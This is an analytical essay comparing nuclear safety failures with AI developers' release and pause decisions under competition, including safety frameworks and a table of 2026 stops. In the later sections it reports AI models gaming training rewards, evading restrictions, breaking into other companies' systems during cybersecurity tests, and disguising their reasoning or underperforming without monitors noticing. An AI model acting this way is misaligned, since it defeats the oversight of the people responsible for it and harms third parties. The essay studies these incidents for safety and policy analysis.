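Japan took its reactors out of service after the 2011 disaster, and Germany decided to give up nuclear power. TEPCO's fear of a shutdown therefore had some basis, although both countries acted after a catastrophe rather than after the building of a new sea wall.

Closing a safe reactor is the opposite error to running a dangerous one, and it can also kill people. Coal or gas plants that replace the reactor's electricity pollute the air, and if electricity becomes more expensive, some people heat their homes less in winter. Researchers count the deaths from pollution by estimating how much each fossil-fuel plant would have generated if the reactors had stayed open, and then how many deaths the extra pollution causes. They can count the deaths from higher prices by comparing winter deaths in regions where prices rose by different amounts. Both methods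 depend on a guess about what would have happened otherwise.

An invented example shows what such estimates would have to establish. Suppose a reactor produces 8 units of electricity a year, fossil fuels replace half of that, and their pollution kills 10 people per unit. Closing the reactor then causes 40 deaths a year from pollution. If an accident would kill 10,000 people, closing the reactor saves lives overall only if the chance of an accident is above 1 in 250 a year. If wind and solar power replace nearly all the electricity, closing the reactor saves lives even when the chance of an accident is much smaller. The calculation leaves out people who lose their homes in an evacuation.

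The case for closing reactors was stronger in Japan than in Germany. Japanese regulators had just learned that a large operator had badly underestimated a hazard and kept quiet about it, so they had good reason to distrust safety assurances about other plants, at least until someone had checked them. The tsunami revealed much less about the physical dangers to German reactors, but it showed that experts in a rich country could be wrong about a plant they had called safe. Many Germans had also opposed nuclear power for other reasons long before 2011.

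Visibility probably pushed both governments towards closing reactors. Voters would know whom to blame for a second meltdown, but nobody can say which deaths from air pollution or cold resulted from closing a reactor. In the terms of the worked example, the governments faced a high penalty for failure and a low one for a needless stop. The closures may still have been right, because voters had also learned something about the risk.

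### Correction from outside

Because of secrecy, the managers of Windscale and Chernobyl did not have to justify a delay in public, but they still had deadlines. Secrecy also made mistakes harder for outsiders to find and correct.

| Accident or discovery | What outsiders heard first | What they learned later | Time between the event and the fuller account |
|---|---|---|---|
| Windscale fire, October 1957 | A less technical version of the inquiry's report | The prime minister had ordered the rewriting | 30 years |
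| Chernobyl explosion, April 1986 | Operators had broken the rules | The design was a major cause, and designers had known of the fault in the rods since 1983 | About 6 years |
| Fukushima meltdowns, March 2011 | The disaster could not have been avoided | TEPCO could have acted but had feared a shutdown | 19 months |
| Hole at Davis-Besse, March 2002 | Acid had eaten through the lid | The regulator had drafted a shutdown order and dropped it | 9 months |

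The delays were shorter in the more open systems, but openness was not the only difference. The hole at Davis-Besse hurt nobody, so officials had less to hide. In all four cases, the fuller account came too late to prevent the event.

The handling of early warnings is a better test. The NRC told every operator about the cracks at Oconee within six months, which led to the inspection that uncovered the hole at Davis-Besse. Finding the hole was partly luck, because the inspectors were looking for cracks and not corrosion. In the Soviet Union, nobody corrected the control rods in the three years between the discovery of their flaw at Ignalina and the explosion at Chernobyl.

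Other Soviet plants did receive a warning about the rods, so secrecy towards the public was only part of the problem. The industry also lacked a regulator that could make the chief designer keep his promise. At Davis-Besse, FirstEnergy gave up six weeks of operation because it knew the NRC could close the plant. The NRC had the evidence and the power to act, and its pressure would have worked even if no newspaper had reported on the case. But a complaint from an advocacy group, the Union of Concerned Scientists, prompted the inspector general's inquiry into why the NRC had settled for so little.

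## AI releases made while competitors were releasing

The NRC could have closed Davis-Besse against its owner's wishes, but AI developers mostly decide for themselves whether a model is safe enough to release. Competitors also often launch models within days of each other, so AI releases are a good place to check whether watching a rival launch leads people to test less or accept more risk. The evidence comes from company documents, public launch dates and many anonymous accounts.

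### From test results to a launch date

A developer first tests what a new model can do, including whether it could help someone make a biological weapon or break into well-protected computers. It then compares the results with its **safety framework**, its published rules for which results require safeguards, a delay or a halt. Williams and Freund write in *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* that Anthropic published the first such framework in September 2023 and that eleven other companies later adopted similar ones.

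OpenAI described its current rules in *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025). A model that reaches the "High" level of a dangerous capability needs safeguards before release, and one that reaches "Critical" also needs them during development. Staff write one report on the model's capabilities and another on its safeguards. The Safety Advisory Group, a committee of the company's safety leaders, reviews both and may recommend release, more tests or stronger protections, and OpenAI's leaders then decide. The company also publishes a system card describing the tests and their results, usually on the day of the launch.

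Anthropic's chief executive and the manager in charge of its scaling policy make the final decision on whether to go ahead. *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) also requires approval from the board and a separate body of trustees if the case for going ahead depends heavily on the risks that other developers' models already create.

At both companies, leaders who answer for revenue also make the final safety decision. OpenAI's committee can only advise, so it has less power than Thiokol, which had an effective veto over the Challenger launch.

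The thresholds also leave room for judgement. A model can reach OpenAI's Critical level in cybersecurity by finding and exploiting unknown flaws in "many hardened real-world critical systems" without human help, and people can disagree about what counts as "many" or "hardened". Anthropic gave up preset tests in October 2024 because they might miss new risks or be needlessly strict. Since then its staff have had to argue that a model is far enough from a threshold. The shuttle programme found it easier to stop for a firm limit than for an argument, but a firm limit on a poorly understood danger can easily be set in the wrong place.

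### ChatGPT and Google

OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022. The New York Times later reported that OpenAI's managers had worried a competitor would release a chatbot first, and that staff had ChatGPT ready 13 days after being told to prepare it.

Google already had a capable chatbot, LaMDA, but had let only small groups of the public try it. In December 2022 CNBC reported that Jeff Dean, who led Google's AI research, had told staff that the company had to be more cautious than a start-up because mistakes could damage its reputation. About a week later The New York Times reported that Google's managers had declared a "code red" and given teams new work. In January the newspaper described an internal presentation with plans for more than 20 products, a faster review process and a reassessment of how much risk to accept. Google announced a chatbot called Bard on 6 February 2023 and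 opened it to users in the United States and Britain on 21 March.

The launch dates are public, but what is known about events inside Google comes from press accounts of meetings and documents. If those accounts are right, a rival's launch made Google willing to take more risk. How much of that change came from being watched is harder to tell. ChatGPT threatened Google's search business, and would have even if no investor or journalist had been paying attention. Google had also learned that millions of people would happily use a chatbot that made mistakes, which might have led a company nobody was watching to revise its estimate of the risk in the same way.

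Investors soon punished Google for a false claim about the James Webb Space Telescope in an advertisement for Bard. On 8 February, the shares of Alphabet, Google's parent company, lost about $100 billion in value, though some of the fall may have reflected disappointment with Google's presentation that day or Microsoft's announcement of a competing product the day before. Google therefore faced a failure penalty as well as a stopping penalty. But anyone could check the claim about the telescope. Investors would not punish a safety flaw so quickly if it took months to appear, so this kind of failure penalty does little to discourage hasty safety tests.

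### GPT-4o and shorter tests

OpenAI launched GPT-4o on 13 May 2024, the day before Google's annual developer conference. Two months later, The Washington Post reported, citing three unnamed people, that some of OpenAI's safety staff had felt pressure to rush their tests to meet the launch date. One of the three said the company had planned the launch party before it knew whether the model was safe. An unnamed member of the team responsible for the tests said the tests had taken a single week and were sufficient, but that this was not the best way to do them. A spokeswoman said OpenAI had not cut corners but recognised that the launch had been stressful for staff.

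The critics and the company broadly agree that the tests were hurried but disagree about whether they were adequate. In a lawsuit filed in August 2025, the parents of a teenager who killed himself allege that OpenAI brought the launch forward to get ahead of Google. This is one party's claim, not witness evidence. William Saunders, a former OpenAI researcher, told a Senate subcommittee in September 2024 that the company had repeatedly put deployment ahead of rigour. He spoke under his own name, which makes his account somewhat more credible, but he had left OpenAI that February, before the tests of GPT-4o.

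OpenAI published the model's system card on 8 August, 87 days after the launch. The card rated the overall risk as medium, and OpenAI's framework allowed release at that level. A longer test would have changed the decision only if it had found something the short one missed.

In April 2025 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI was giving staff and outside testers days to examine new models, compared with six months for GPT-4. The newspaper cited eight people familiar with the tests and attributed the shorter testing to competition. METR, an outside group that tests AI models, said publicly that it had examined OpenAI's o3 model in a relatively short time. Particle.news' *OpenAI Updates Safety Framework to Allow Adjustments Based on Competitor Actions* reports criticism of the compressed testing and of the release of another model, GPT-4.1, without the usual safety report. OpenAI said that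 GPT-4.1 did not need one because it was not a frontier model.

OpenAI explained the shorter tests by saying that models were improving more often, sometimes without a major new training run, and that it had built automated tests to keep up. *OpenAI says it may adjust its safety requirements* (2025) describes the automation as a way to speed up product development, which fits both OpenAI's explanation and that of its critics.

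The number of days is a poor measure of how thoroughly a company tests. Suppose a flaw takes one expert 60 days to find on average, with the same chance of success each day. She has an 11% chance of finding it in a week and a 95% chance in six months. Ten equally good experts working separately would have a 69% chance in a week. Automation could do better still if the flaw is of a known type, but it would help less with a danger that nobody has thought of. One person who had tested GPT-4 told the Financial Times that some dangerous abilities were found only after two months.

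A developer can also have a good reason to test less often. In October 2024 Anthropic extended the interval between its full assessments from three months to six, because the shorter gap had made teams test often instead of thoroughly. An outsider would find it hard to tell whether a company made such a change for that reason or to save time.

### Rules that depend on what rivals do

Some safety frameworks now refer to competitors directly. OpenAI's April 2025 framework allows it to adjust its requirements if another frontier developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI would first have to confirm that the risks had changed, acknowledge the adjustment publicly, check that it did not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, and keep its own safeguards more protective than that developer's. Fortune (2025) reported criticism of the clause. The criticism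 is understandable, because one careless company could give the others grounds to relax their safeguards.

The condition about overall risk offers less protection than it seems to. Suppose criminals could use either of two unprotected models for the same attack, and the chance of a disaster is 4% with one model available and 6% with both. Each company can truthfully say that withdrawing its own model would lower the risk by only two percentage points, even though withdrawing both would lower it by six.

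Anthropic changed its policy more radically on 24 February 2026. It had promised not to train or release models capable of catastrophic harm without safeguards that kept the risk acceptable. Its new policy separates what the company will do alone from what it recommends for the whole industry, and many of the stronger safeguards are now only recommendations. According to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*, an executive told TIME that unilateral commitments made no sense "if competitors are blazing ahead". Anthropic argues in writing that if careful developers pause while others continue, the least careful will set the pace, and the careful ones will lose their chance to do safety research.

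In two situations, Anthropic still promises to delay a model that could replace its entire research staff or dramatically speed up AI progress. If it has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have such a model, it will wait until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer believes it has a significant lead. If it has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model can make that argument, it will wait until its own protections are at least as good. City AM's *Anthropic ditches AI safety policy to keep up with OpenAI* reported that pauses would no longer apply when Anthropic believed it was not ahead. This leaves out the second situation. Anthropic added in April that it might also pause in other cases, without promising to.

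Both promises require evidence about competitors, so Anthropic is free to continue if it doesn't know enough about them, and it admits that it often won't know enough. If it had four relevant competitors, each with an independent 80% chance of providing convincing evidence of its safeguards, Anthropic would have evidence about all four only 41% of the time. In this case, letting rivals see more of each other's work would make a promise to stop more likely to take effect.

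The Anthropic employee who led the rewriting, Holden Karnofsky, gave his own reasons in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026). He expects a long period in which a developer can show neither that its models are safe nor that they are dangerous, and thinks a company pausing alone during that period would seem to be raising a false alarm. In May 2025, for example, Anthropic adopted stronger protections because it could no longer make a good enough case that a particular risk was low. More than nine months later, after much research, it still had no compelling evidence that the risk was high.

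Karnofsky's account is also rare first-hand evidence of how a public promise affects the people who have to keep it. Anthropic's framework was supposed to work partly through embarrassment, because a company that has published a standard will try hard to meet it. Karnofsky believes this worked for one goal. He says that without something like the framework, Anthropic would not have made its models so hard to trick into helping with chemical and biological weapons.

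But he also writes that the company's risk assessment felt subject to "distortive pressure". Williams and Freund explain that if Anthropic declared that a model had crossed a high threshold, it would need very expensive safeguards or have to pause, so it had a reason not to declare it. The loan officers who avoided downgrading borrowers had a similar incentive. An equally strict secret rule would have created the same incentive, although Anthropic could have dropped it without anyone noticing. Karnofsky had also spent a year arguing for the change, which gave him a reason to see the old policy's faults.

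Williams and Freund, writing for the research organisation GovAI, think dropping the promise makes Anthropic more likely to release a model with unacceptable risks. The company would have faced public scrutiny for breaking the promise, while keeping it would have shown that the company took the danger seriously and might have prompted others to act. They doubt that a report admitting unacceptable risk while justifying a release would have the same effect. They also worry that other companies will weaken their own promises.

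They still ended up more favourable than they began, particularly because Anthropic had also promised to be more transparent by publishing safety goals and regular reports on its models' risks. Losing the promise to pause worried them less than it worried others, partly because they had never thought Anthropic was likely to pause and partly because the promise had always been conditional. The old policy's escape clause at first applied only in an extreme emergency, and later applied whenever a rival was about to cross a threshold without equivalent safeguards. They prefer an honest policy to a promise the company would not keep. The promise's value depends largely on whether Anthropic would have kept it despite serious harm to itself, and the company changed the policy before anyone could find out.

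Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* reports that more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies signed a petition for an international framework to slow development. The signatories said no company could slow down alone because of "intense competitive pressure." They gave their names, and the statement does not flatter their employers, but it describes the industry as a whole, so it cannot show that competition changed any particular release.

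### GPT-6 Astra

OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September 2026 and published much more about that decision while making it than it had with GPT-4o. On 7 August, it announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out that the model had reached the Critical level in cybersecurity, a conclusion it had come to the night before. It paused any internal work with Astra that did not yet meet stricter security rules. *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) reported that many of those tasks were still on hold eleven days later.

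On 1 September OpenAI said in *Path to Astra* (2026) that Astra was its first model to meet the Critical threshold and that its safeguards were good enough for release. It told reporters that a broad release was coming soon but would not give a date, according to Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026). Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.1 the same day, according to 9to5Mac. OpenAI began releasing Astra on 3 September but limited its most advanced cybersecurity functions to a small group of testers.

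OpenAI compared Astra with its previous leading model, GPT-5.6 Sol. The figures below come from *Path to Astra* and OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026). The third row describes tests by Irregular, an outside security company.

| Test | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Refused forbidden cyber requests designed to get past its training | 59% | 91.5% |
| Tried to break into surrounding systems instead of doing its task | 56% of tests | None |
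| Challenges solved in attacking real software and hardware | 34 of 226 | 86 of 226 |
| Disguised or reshaped its written reasoning when told to (medium-length reasoning) | 16.1% | 60.9% |

Astra was therefore more dangerous than its predecessor if misused and better behaved in most tests, but harder to supervise. The last row matters because OpenAI looks for misconduct partly by monitoring the reasoning a model writes before it acts. When OpenAI told Astra to deliberately do badly on a test, the monitors did not detect it. OpenAI disclosed this on launch day in *Safety overview* (2026). It said it was still confident in releasing the model because other tests showed Astra was more likely than GPT-5.6 Sol to respect safety and security restrictions. It also said the evasion findings came largely from tests in which it had instructed Astra to evade the monitors.

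OpenAI's handling of Astra suggests that competition did not simply override caution. OpenAI delayed parts of Astra's development and release for several weeks. It estimated that its new monitoring used about 20% as much computing power as the activity it monitored, and it warned customers that the safeguards would sometimes interrupt legitimate work. It also chose the stricter classification when the evidence was mixed. Its own experts watched Astra break into a hardened browser without help, but Irregular saw no successful attack on a fully hardened target.

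Public attention may have helped safety, because after the announcement of 7 August a release without visible new safeguards would have looked reckless. But calling a model too capable to release without special protection is also good advertising, so the strict classification may have been less of a sacrifice for OpenAI than it seems. In its announcements, OpenAI defended the release by citing its safeguards, not its clause about competitors.

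Restricting the cyber functions also made the decision easier. In the worked example, success is worth 10 and failure is worth −990. A full release with a 2% chance of failure would be worth about −10 on average, so the company should not go ahead. If leaving out the most dangerous functions reduces the value of success to 8 and the chance of failure to 0.5%, the release is worth about 3 on average. A developer under pressure to respond to a rival can then release a restricted version without accepting the full risk, if the restrictions work.

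The dates alone cannot show whether Anthropic's launch made OpenAI hurry. OpenAI declared its safeguards sufficient on the day Fable 5.1 came out, so it must have done most of the work earlier. Reacting to that launch could have brought Astra forward by only a few days, unless OpenAI knew of Anthropic's plans in advance. With so many launches in the industry, some also fall close together by chance. If competitors made 24 important releases a year at random times, any given launch would have an 18% chance of coming within three days after one of them.

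OpenAI's later corrections are equally ambiguous. On 9 September it revised the system card to explain which alignment tests (tests of whether a model behaves as intended) it had built after training, and how the test of breaking into surrounding systems related to training. A model trained on cases similar to those in a test may do well on it and still fail in new situations. OpenAI also added that finding no failures in these tests did not prove the model reliable. Staff may have left these points out because they were in a hurry, or they may have done a normal review and then conscientiously answered readers' questions.

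To settle the matter, an outsider would need to know when the Safety Advisory Group made its recommendation, which planned tests, if any, staff had not finished, and what launch date OpenAI's internal calendar gave before 1 September. If the calendar already gave 3 September, Anthropic's launch did not change the date. If OpenAI changed the date after 1 September and dropped tests to meet the new one, that would be strong evidence of either a distortion or ordinary competitive pressure, and telling the two apart would take further evidence.

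### Data on testing times and rival launches

Nobody appears to have published a dataset that relates testing times, late system cards or launch dates to competitors' launches. Researchers could assemble the public dates fairly easily, but they would learn little from them. A system card can be late because staff skipped tests or because they tested well but were slow to write up the results, and a model's launch date doesn't show when its testing began.

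For each model, a useful dataset would record when the release version was ready, when inside and outside testers got access to it, which tests they planned and which they finished. It would also record the committee's recommendation, every planned launch date and the day the company learned of a rival's plans. The dataset should include models that companies delayed or never released.

The best comparison would use rival launches that surprised a company. If tests already under way became shorter after such a launch, and similar tests at other times did not, the launch would be a likely cause. Researchers would have to compare models of similar capability, since a small update needs less testing than a new flagship, and account for how much of the testing was automated.

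Even with good records, researchers might need years to detect an effect. Suppose tests last 30 days on average, with a standard deviation of 15 days, and a rival's launch shortens them by five days. A researcher would need about 140 releases that followed a rival's launch and 140 that did not to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. If the twelve companies with safety frameworks each made four major releases a year, collecting that many would take almost six years. In the meantime, a few detailed internal records could be more useful. In November 2026, OpenAI announced in *Our first phase of embedded assessments* that four outside organisations, including METR, would begin assessing its models and safeguards from inside the company. These assessors would be well placed to record when a launch date moved and which tests the company then shortened.

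## AI pauses, delays and withheld models

Outsiders know little about how a rival's launch changes a developer's tests, but OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta disclosed at least 13 occasions in 2026 when they paused training or testing, delayed a model or withheld one. In several cases, nobody outside the company knew until work had resumed. These cases therefore offer a rough way to check whether being watched makes a developer more or less willing to stop.

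### Withheld models

In February 2019 OpenAI announced GPT-2, a model that could write fairly convincing articles, but withheld the largest version for fear that people would use it for spam and fake news. It published larger versions in stages and the full model that November, a few months after other researchers had released a copy of their own. OpenAI said it had seen no strong evidence of misuse, which could mean either that the danger was small or that the gradual release had worked. Fortune (2025) reported that Miles Brundage, OpenAI's former head of policy research, accused the company of rewriting its history in a way that favoured releasing models unless there was incontrovertible evidence of immediate danger.

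In April 2026, Anthropic withheld Claude Mythos Preview from the general public and gave access only to selected organisations. According to Axios, the company revealed on 7 April that the model could find and exploit security flaws that had gone unnoticed in widely used software for nearly two decades. On 9 June, it launched Claude Fable 5 for the general public, with safeguards against such use, and the less restricted Mythos 5 for vetted partners.

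Three days later the US government ordered Anthropic to cut off every foreign national from both models. Bloomberg's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026) reported that a US official had confirmed the order came from the Commerce Department. Anthropic disabled the models for everybody to be sure it complied. In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the company said that the letter gave no details, but that it understood the concern to be a way of getting round Fable 5's safeguards. American Companies attributes the discovery to researchers at Amazon. Anthropic had seen the technique find only a few minor, known flaws, and warned that the same standard would halt nearly all new releases in the industry.

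According to Bright Defense's *Claude Fable 5 Restored After U.S. Lifts Export Controls*, cybersecurity executives and researchers asked the department to reverse the order, and it did on 30 June. Fable 5 returned the next day with a new filter against the technique. Because the department used its legal power to impose this stop, the case can't show how an audience affects a developer's own choice. But Anthropic fought the order in public, although it says governments should be able to block unsafe models.

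### Stops that outsiders could not see

In *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (31 August 2026), Anthropic disclosed two stops from earlier in the year. In February it discarded three days of training on Mythos Preview because the model was learning to earn rewards without doing its tasks properly. In April it froze changes to its training tasks for about a month, and found faults in more than 10% of the tasks. It had also moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy work, and paused most new product features.

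OpenAI disclosed a similar stop on 20 July, in *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026). It had paused internal use of a model designed to work alone for long periods, because the model kept finding ways round restrictions. OpenAI restored limited access several weeks before it told the public about the pause.

In early July, OpenAI also decided in private to continue cybersecurity tests in which AI agents had found ways to reach the internet and shared them with one another. The agents' activity had also brought down an internal system. According to OpenAI, its security team opened an incident on 5 July, made repairs and let the tests resume. Within two weeks, Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, detected an intrusion that OpenAI later traced to its own models. OpenAI acknowledges in its technical report that some early signals could have led it to respond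 sooner.

### After the July breach

OpenAI announced on 21 July that its models had broken into Hugging Face. It then paused some of its training for two weeks, and described the pause on 18 August, after it had ended. Altman also said, possibly before 18 August, that the breach had forced the company to pause training. OpenAI's largest planned training run stayed on hold until 28 August.

Two days after OpenAI's announcement, Anthropic began checking its own records for similar incidents. It found that Claude models had broken into the systems of three organisations during tests, and it stopped all its cybersecurity tests on the first day of the review. It disclosed this a week later in *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026). It also paused its riskier training tasks for several weeks, but the public did not learn about the pause until 31 August,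 when most of the tasks had resumed.

OpenAI paused its most advanced training again on 20 September, after a research model used a configuration error to get limited access to the internet. It announced this within a week. According to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026), training restarted on 1 October but OpenAI did not say so until 23 October. The models now train without access to the live internet.

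On 28 September OpenAI confirmed that it was holding back GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October, according to CNA's *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests* (2026). CBS News quoted its head of safety systems, Saachi Jain, telling reporters that the model "didn't quite meet the bar" for staying within its instructions and for how it reported its work to users.

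Anthropic delayed the start of training for its next model by six weeks, from November to January. UNN's *Anthropic took a "pause" and postponed training a new AI model* (2026) adds that Anthropic would wait longer if it was not satisfied with its progress by January, and had postponed full internal use of a new model.

Meta has said much less. ETV Bharat's *Zuckerberg Says Meta Delayed Muse AI Launch Over Safety Concerns* (2026) reported that Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, had mentioned a delay to the company's Muse model in September.

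| What stopped | When it began | When outsiders learned of it | Trigger | What rivals were doing | How it ended |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI: release of the full GPT-2 | February 2019 | At once | Fear of misuse | Other researchers built a copy | Full release in November 2019 |
| Anthropic: Mythos Preview training | February 2026 | 31 August, after it ended | Model gaming its tasks | OpenAI launched its first model rated High for cybersecurity | Resumed from an earlier point |
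| Anthropic: changes to training tasks | April | 31 August, after it ended | Faulty tasks | No announced pauses | Resumed after about a month |
| Anthropic: public release of Mythos Preview | April | At once | Ability to attack software | No announced pauses | Fable 5 launched in June |
| US government: Fable 5 and Mythos 5 | 12 June | At once | A way round the safeguards | OpenAI kept GPT-5.5 on sale | Fable 5 returned on 1 July |
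| OpenAI: internal use of a long-running model | Before July | 20 July, after it ended | Model evading restrictions | Anthropic launched Fable 5 in June | Limited access restored |
| OpenAI: some frontier training | July | Details on 18 August, after it ended | Hugging Face breach | Anthropic also paused work | Resumed after two weeks; largest run restarted on 28 August |
| Anthropic: cybersecurity tests | 23 July | 30 July | Claude's breaches | OpenAI had just disclosed its own breach | Resumed by 31 August |
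| Anthropic: riskier training tasks | July or August | 31 August, when most had resumed | Claude's breaches | OpenAI also paused work | Some still on hold on 31 August |
| OpenAI: parts of the work on GPT-6 Astra | 7 August | At once | Cybersecurity test results | Anthropic had also halted tests | Release began on 3 September |
| Meta: Muse | Unclear | By September | Safety and security concerns | OpenAI and Anthropic called for a slower pace | Unclear |
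| OpenAI: most advanced training | 20 September | Within a week | Model reached the internet | Anthropic called for a slower pace | Resumed on 1 October, disclosed on 23 October |
| OpenAI: release of GPT-6.1 Astra | 28 September | At once, through the press | Internal test results | Anthropic kept releasing models | October release dropped |
| Anthropic: training of its next model | Due to start in November | 26 October, in a filing | No incident, by its own account | OpenAI had resumed training | January at the earliest |
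| Anthropic: general release of new frontier models | By November | 30 November | Safety work had to keep pace | OpenAI called for guardrails | Still in force when announced |

Excluding GPT-2, the government's order and Meta's delay leaves twelve stops. Developers disclosed five of these only after the stops had wholly or mostly ended, and all five concerned work inside the company. In all four cases where developers withheld a model from the public, they disclosed the decision while the model was still unavailable. Customers and reporters notice a missing model, but nobody outside the company can see that a training run has halted, so the later disclosure of internal stops doesn't mean developers were embarrassed by them.

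### Whether observation discouraged stops

If observers discourage stopping, developers will probably stop more readily when nobody can see them. The five hidden stops are consistent with this, and there may have been many more. If developers eventually disclose one in four hidden stops, for example, there would be about 20 in total. But the record is even less complete on how often developers had private doubts and carried on, so nobody can calculate how readily they stop.

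In early July, OpenAI let its cybersecurity tests resume within days of halting them. Nobody outside the company knew about the incident, so the public would not have respected it less for a longer halt. Its staff may not have understood how serious the agents' behaviour was. Keeping an incident private removes the public penalty for stopping, but it doesn't help staff recognise how serious the incident is.

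Some of the public stops came with reassurances, which is weak evidence that developers expected a penalty for stopping. When OpenAI paused parts of its work on Astra in August, it said it would eventually release the model, according to Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026). Anthropic named January as its earliest date for training. Customers and investors would want to know such things anyway, so the companies may not have feared looking weak.

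OpenAI's silence in October suggests the opposite. A company that was losing respect because of a pause should be eager to announce that it is back at work, but OpenAI waited 22 days, as though it was at least as worried about looking reckless. It may also have waited for security reasons, because during the pause it had found a flaw in Brotli, a widely used data-compression tool, and publishing the details before Brotli's developers released a fix would have helped attackers.

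The silence could also have affected rivals. A competitor that slowed down in early October because OpenAI had paused would have been relying on information up to three weeks out of date.

### Whether public incidents forced stops

Four of the twelve stops began within about three weeks of OpenAI's announcement about Hugging Face. If the stops had been spread evenly from February to November, fewer than one would be expected in that time. The reputation models predict such a cluster after a shared shock, including stops by people who already had doubts. Anthropic's freeze in April shows that it already had doubts.

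But a breach at one company also helps others know what to look for. Anthropic searched 141,006 test runs because of what had happened at OpenAI, and it found real incidents. It stopped its tests a week before the incidents became public. The two affected organisations it had reached by then had not noticed anything, so public anger cannot have forced it to stop. Anthropic may have expected the story to come out eventually, but with the same information it would have had good reason to stop even if nobody else would ever find out.

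The longer pause in its riskier training is harder to explain because it overlapped with the press coverage. On 4 August the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests models, also reported that Mythos 5 had taken unauthorised actions on the internet during one of its tests.

The closest comparison between a private incident and a public one comes from OpenAI in July. It let its tests resume within days of a problem that only its own staff knew about, but paused training for two weeks after a second incident became public. The second incident was also much worse, since the models had by then broken into another company, so OpenAI might have reacted the same way even if Hugging Face had told nobody else.

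Several later stops were not responses to a public incident. OpenAI halted its training on 20 September before outsiders knew that a model had reached the internet, and it held back GPT-6.1 Astra because of internal tests. The Associated Press reported that Amodei said no specific incident or concern led to Anthropic's delay in November. But after the summer, every developer knew how another breach would look, and fear of a future scandal can influence a decision as much as a current scandal can.

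A public incident does not always lead to a public stop. KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model* reports that Google acknowledged in September, after an inquiry from the Wall Street Journal, that its Gemini model had broken into three companies during a test in May. KTVU mentions no pause at Google, so if the company stopped its tests in May, it did so quietly.

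### Whether caution was publicity

Some critics saw Anthropic's refusal to release Mythos Preview as a publicity stunt. The company was expected to go public later in the year, and the organisations that received early access were also potential customers. OpenAI published its account of its training pause on the same day as a TIME interview in which Altman put safety above any company's momentum, according to Forkast.

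Anthropic's stops in February and April are evidence against this reading, because the company did not mention them for months. It did eventually get some benefit from them, because they showed a history of caution in a post about how its models had broken into other organisations' systems. A developer can stop for safety reasons and decide later whether to publicise it.

Withholding Mythos may also have hurt Anthropic badly, because the warning about the model may have made officials more willing to intervene. Axios reported that the news about Mythos pushed the Trump administration into acting as a gatekeeper for the industry. Two months later, the administration's order cut off Anthropic's customers from its best models for almost three weeks.

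The timing of the November announcement is ambiguous evidence of whether Anthropic wanted publicity. Scripps News notes that Amodei published his essay 11 days after Anthropic's shares began trading, which was too late to raise the price of the shares it had just sold. The earlier disclosure, in the October filing, was hardly an advertisement, because companies selling shares must warn investors about important risks. However, UNN reported that the share price had fallen below the offer price in the week before the essay. Anthropic's founders and staff presumably held many shares, so they still had a reason to want good publicity.

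A day before AI executives met President Trump and Altman spoke at OpenAI's developer conference, the company confirmed that it was withholding GPT-6.1 Astra, according to Beaumont's *OpenAI delays new AI model over security concerns*. The news made the company look responsible in Washington, but it was awkward to tell developers that a new product was not ready. OpenAI may not have chosen the date, because the Wall Street Journal broke the story.

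Cost is the best test of sincerity, since a company that cared only about appearances would avoid an expensive stop. OpenAI said its new security measures had "incurred great cost" but gave no figure. Experts told Fortune (2026) that the computing power OpenAI used to investigate the Hugging Face breach had probably cost between $4 million and $15 million, a small sum for a company of its size. Delays to a major model could cost far more, but outsiders cannot check how long the work would have taken without them.

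Anthropic also introduced a 14-day wait before it uses a new model to help build the next one. UNN points out that Amodei recommends 60 to 90 days, and attributes the difference to pressure from investors. Another possible reason is that outsiders give a company credit for having a waiting period but can't tell how long it should be, so the company gets most of the credit even for a short one. Amodei has said that Anthropic may lengthen the wait over time.

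In the same remarks, Zuckerberg implied that the industry did not need a general slowdown, and offered Meta's delay as an example of a company managing the risk by itself. That argument would be useful to Meta whether or not the delay was necessary.

None of this rules out genuine concern, because a company may advertise a stop that it would have made anyway. The hidden stops show that developers sometimes stop even when the public doesn't know about it.

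### What employees and executives say they would do

People at these companies have also said they want to slow down if others do. In the petition mentioned earlier, "Pacing the Frontier", employees ask the US government to support an international framework for slowing AI development. Altman told reporters that OpenAI had helped shape the wording, so the petition is not simply a protest by staff against their employers. Leo Gao, a signatory from OpenAI, compared a possible explosion in AI capabilities to a runaway nuclear chain reaction.

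Anthropic called for a globally coordinated way to pause development in June, and in August it asked for a lawful and verifiable mechanism. In his November essay, Amodei argued for a slower pace but called a complete pause "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because authoritarian states might then build powerful AI first. He added that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that nobody could build AI safely. Altman has endorsed slowing down, and both he and Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, have previously said they would be willing to stop if others did.

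These statements are weak evidence of what the companies would do, mainly because the condition has never been met. An executive who doesn't expect everyone else to stop loses little by promising to stop if they do. Suppose 95% of sincere executives would make such a promise, and 80% of insincere ones would too. Someone who thought there was a 50% chance that an executive was sincere should raise that to only 54% after hearing the promise.

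The condition that others pause too is also vague. If "others" includes every company in China, an executive can continue development for years without breaking the promise. A rule for all companies might also help the leading ones by holding back competitors that are catching up. And a developer can drop its promise before anyone tests it, as Anthropic did in February 2026 with its earlier commitment to pause.

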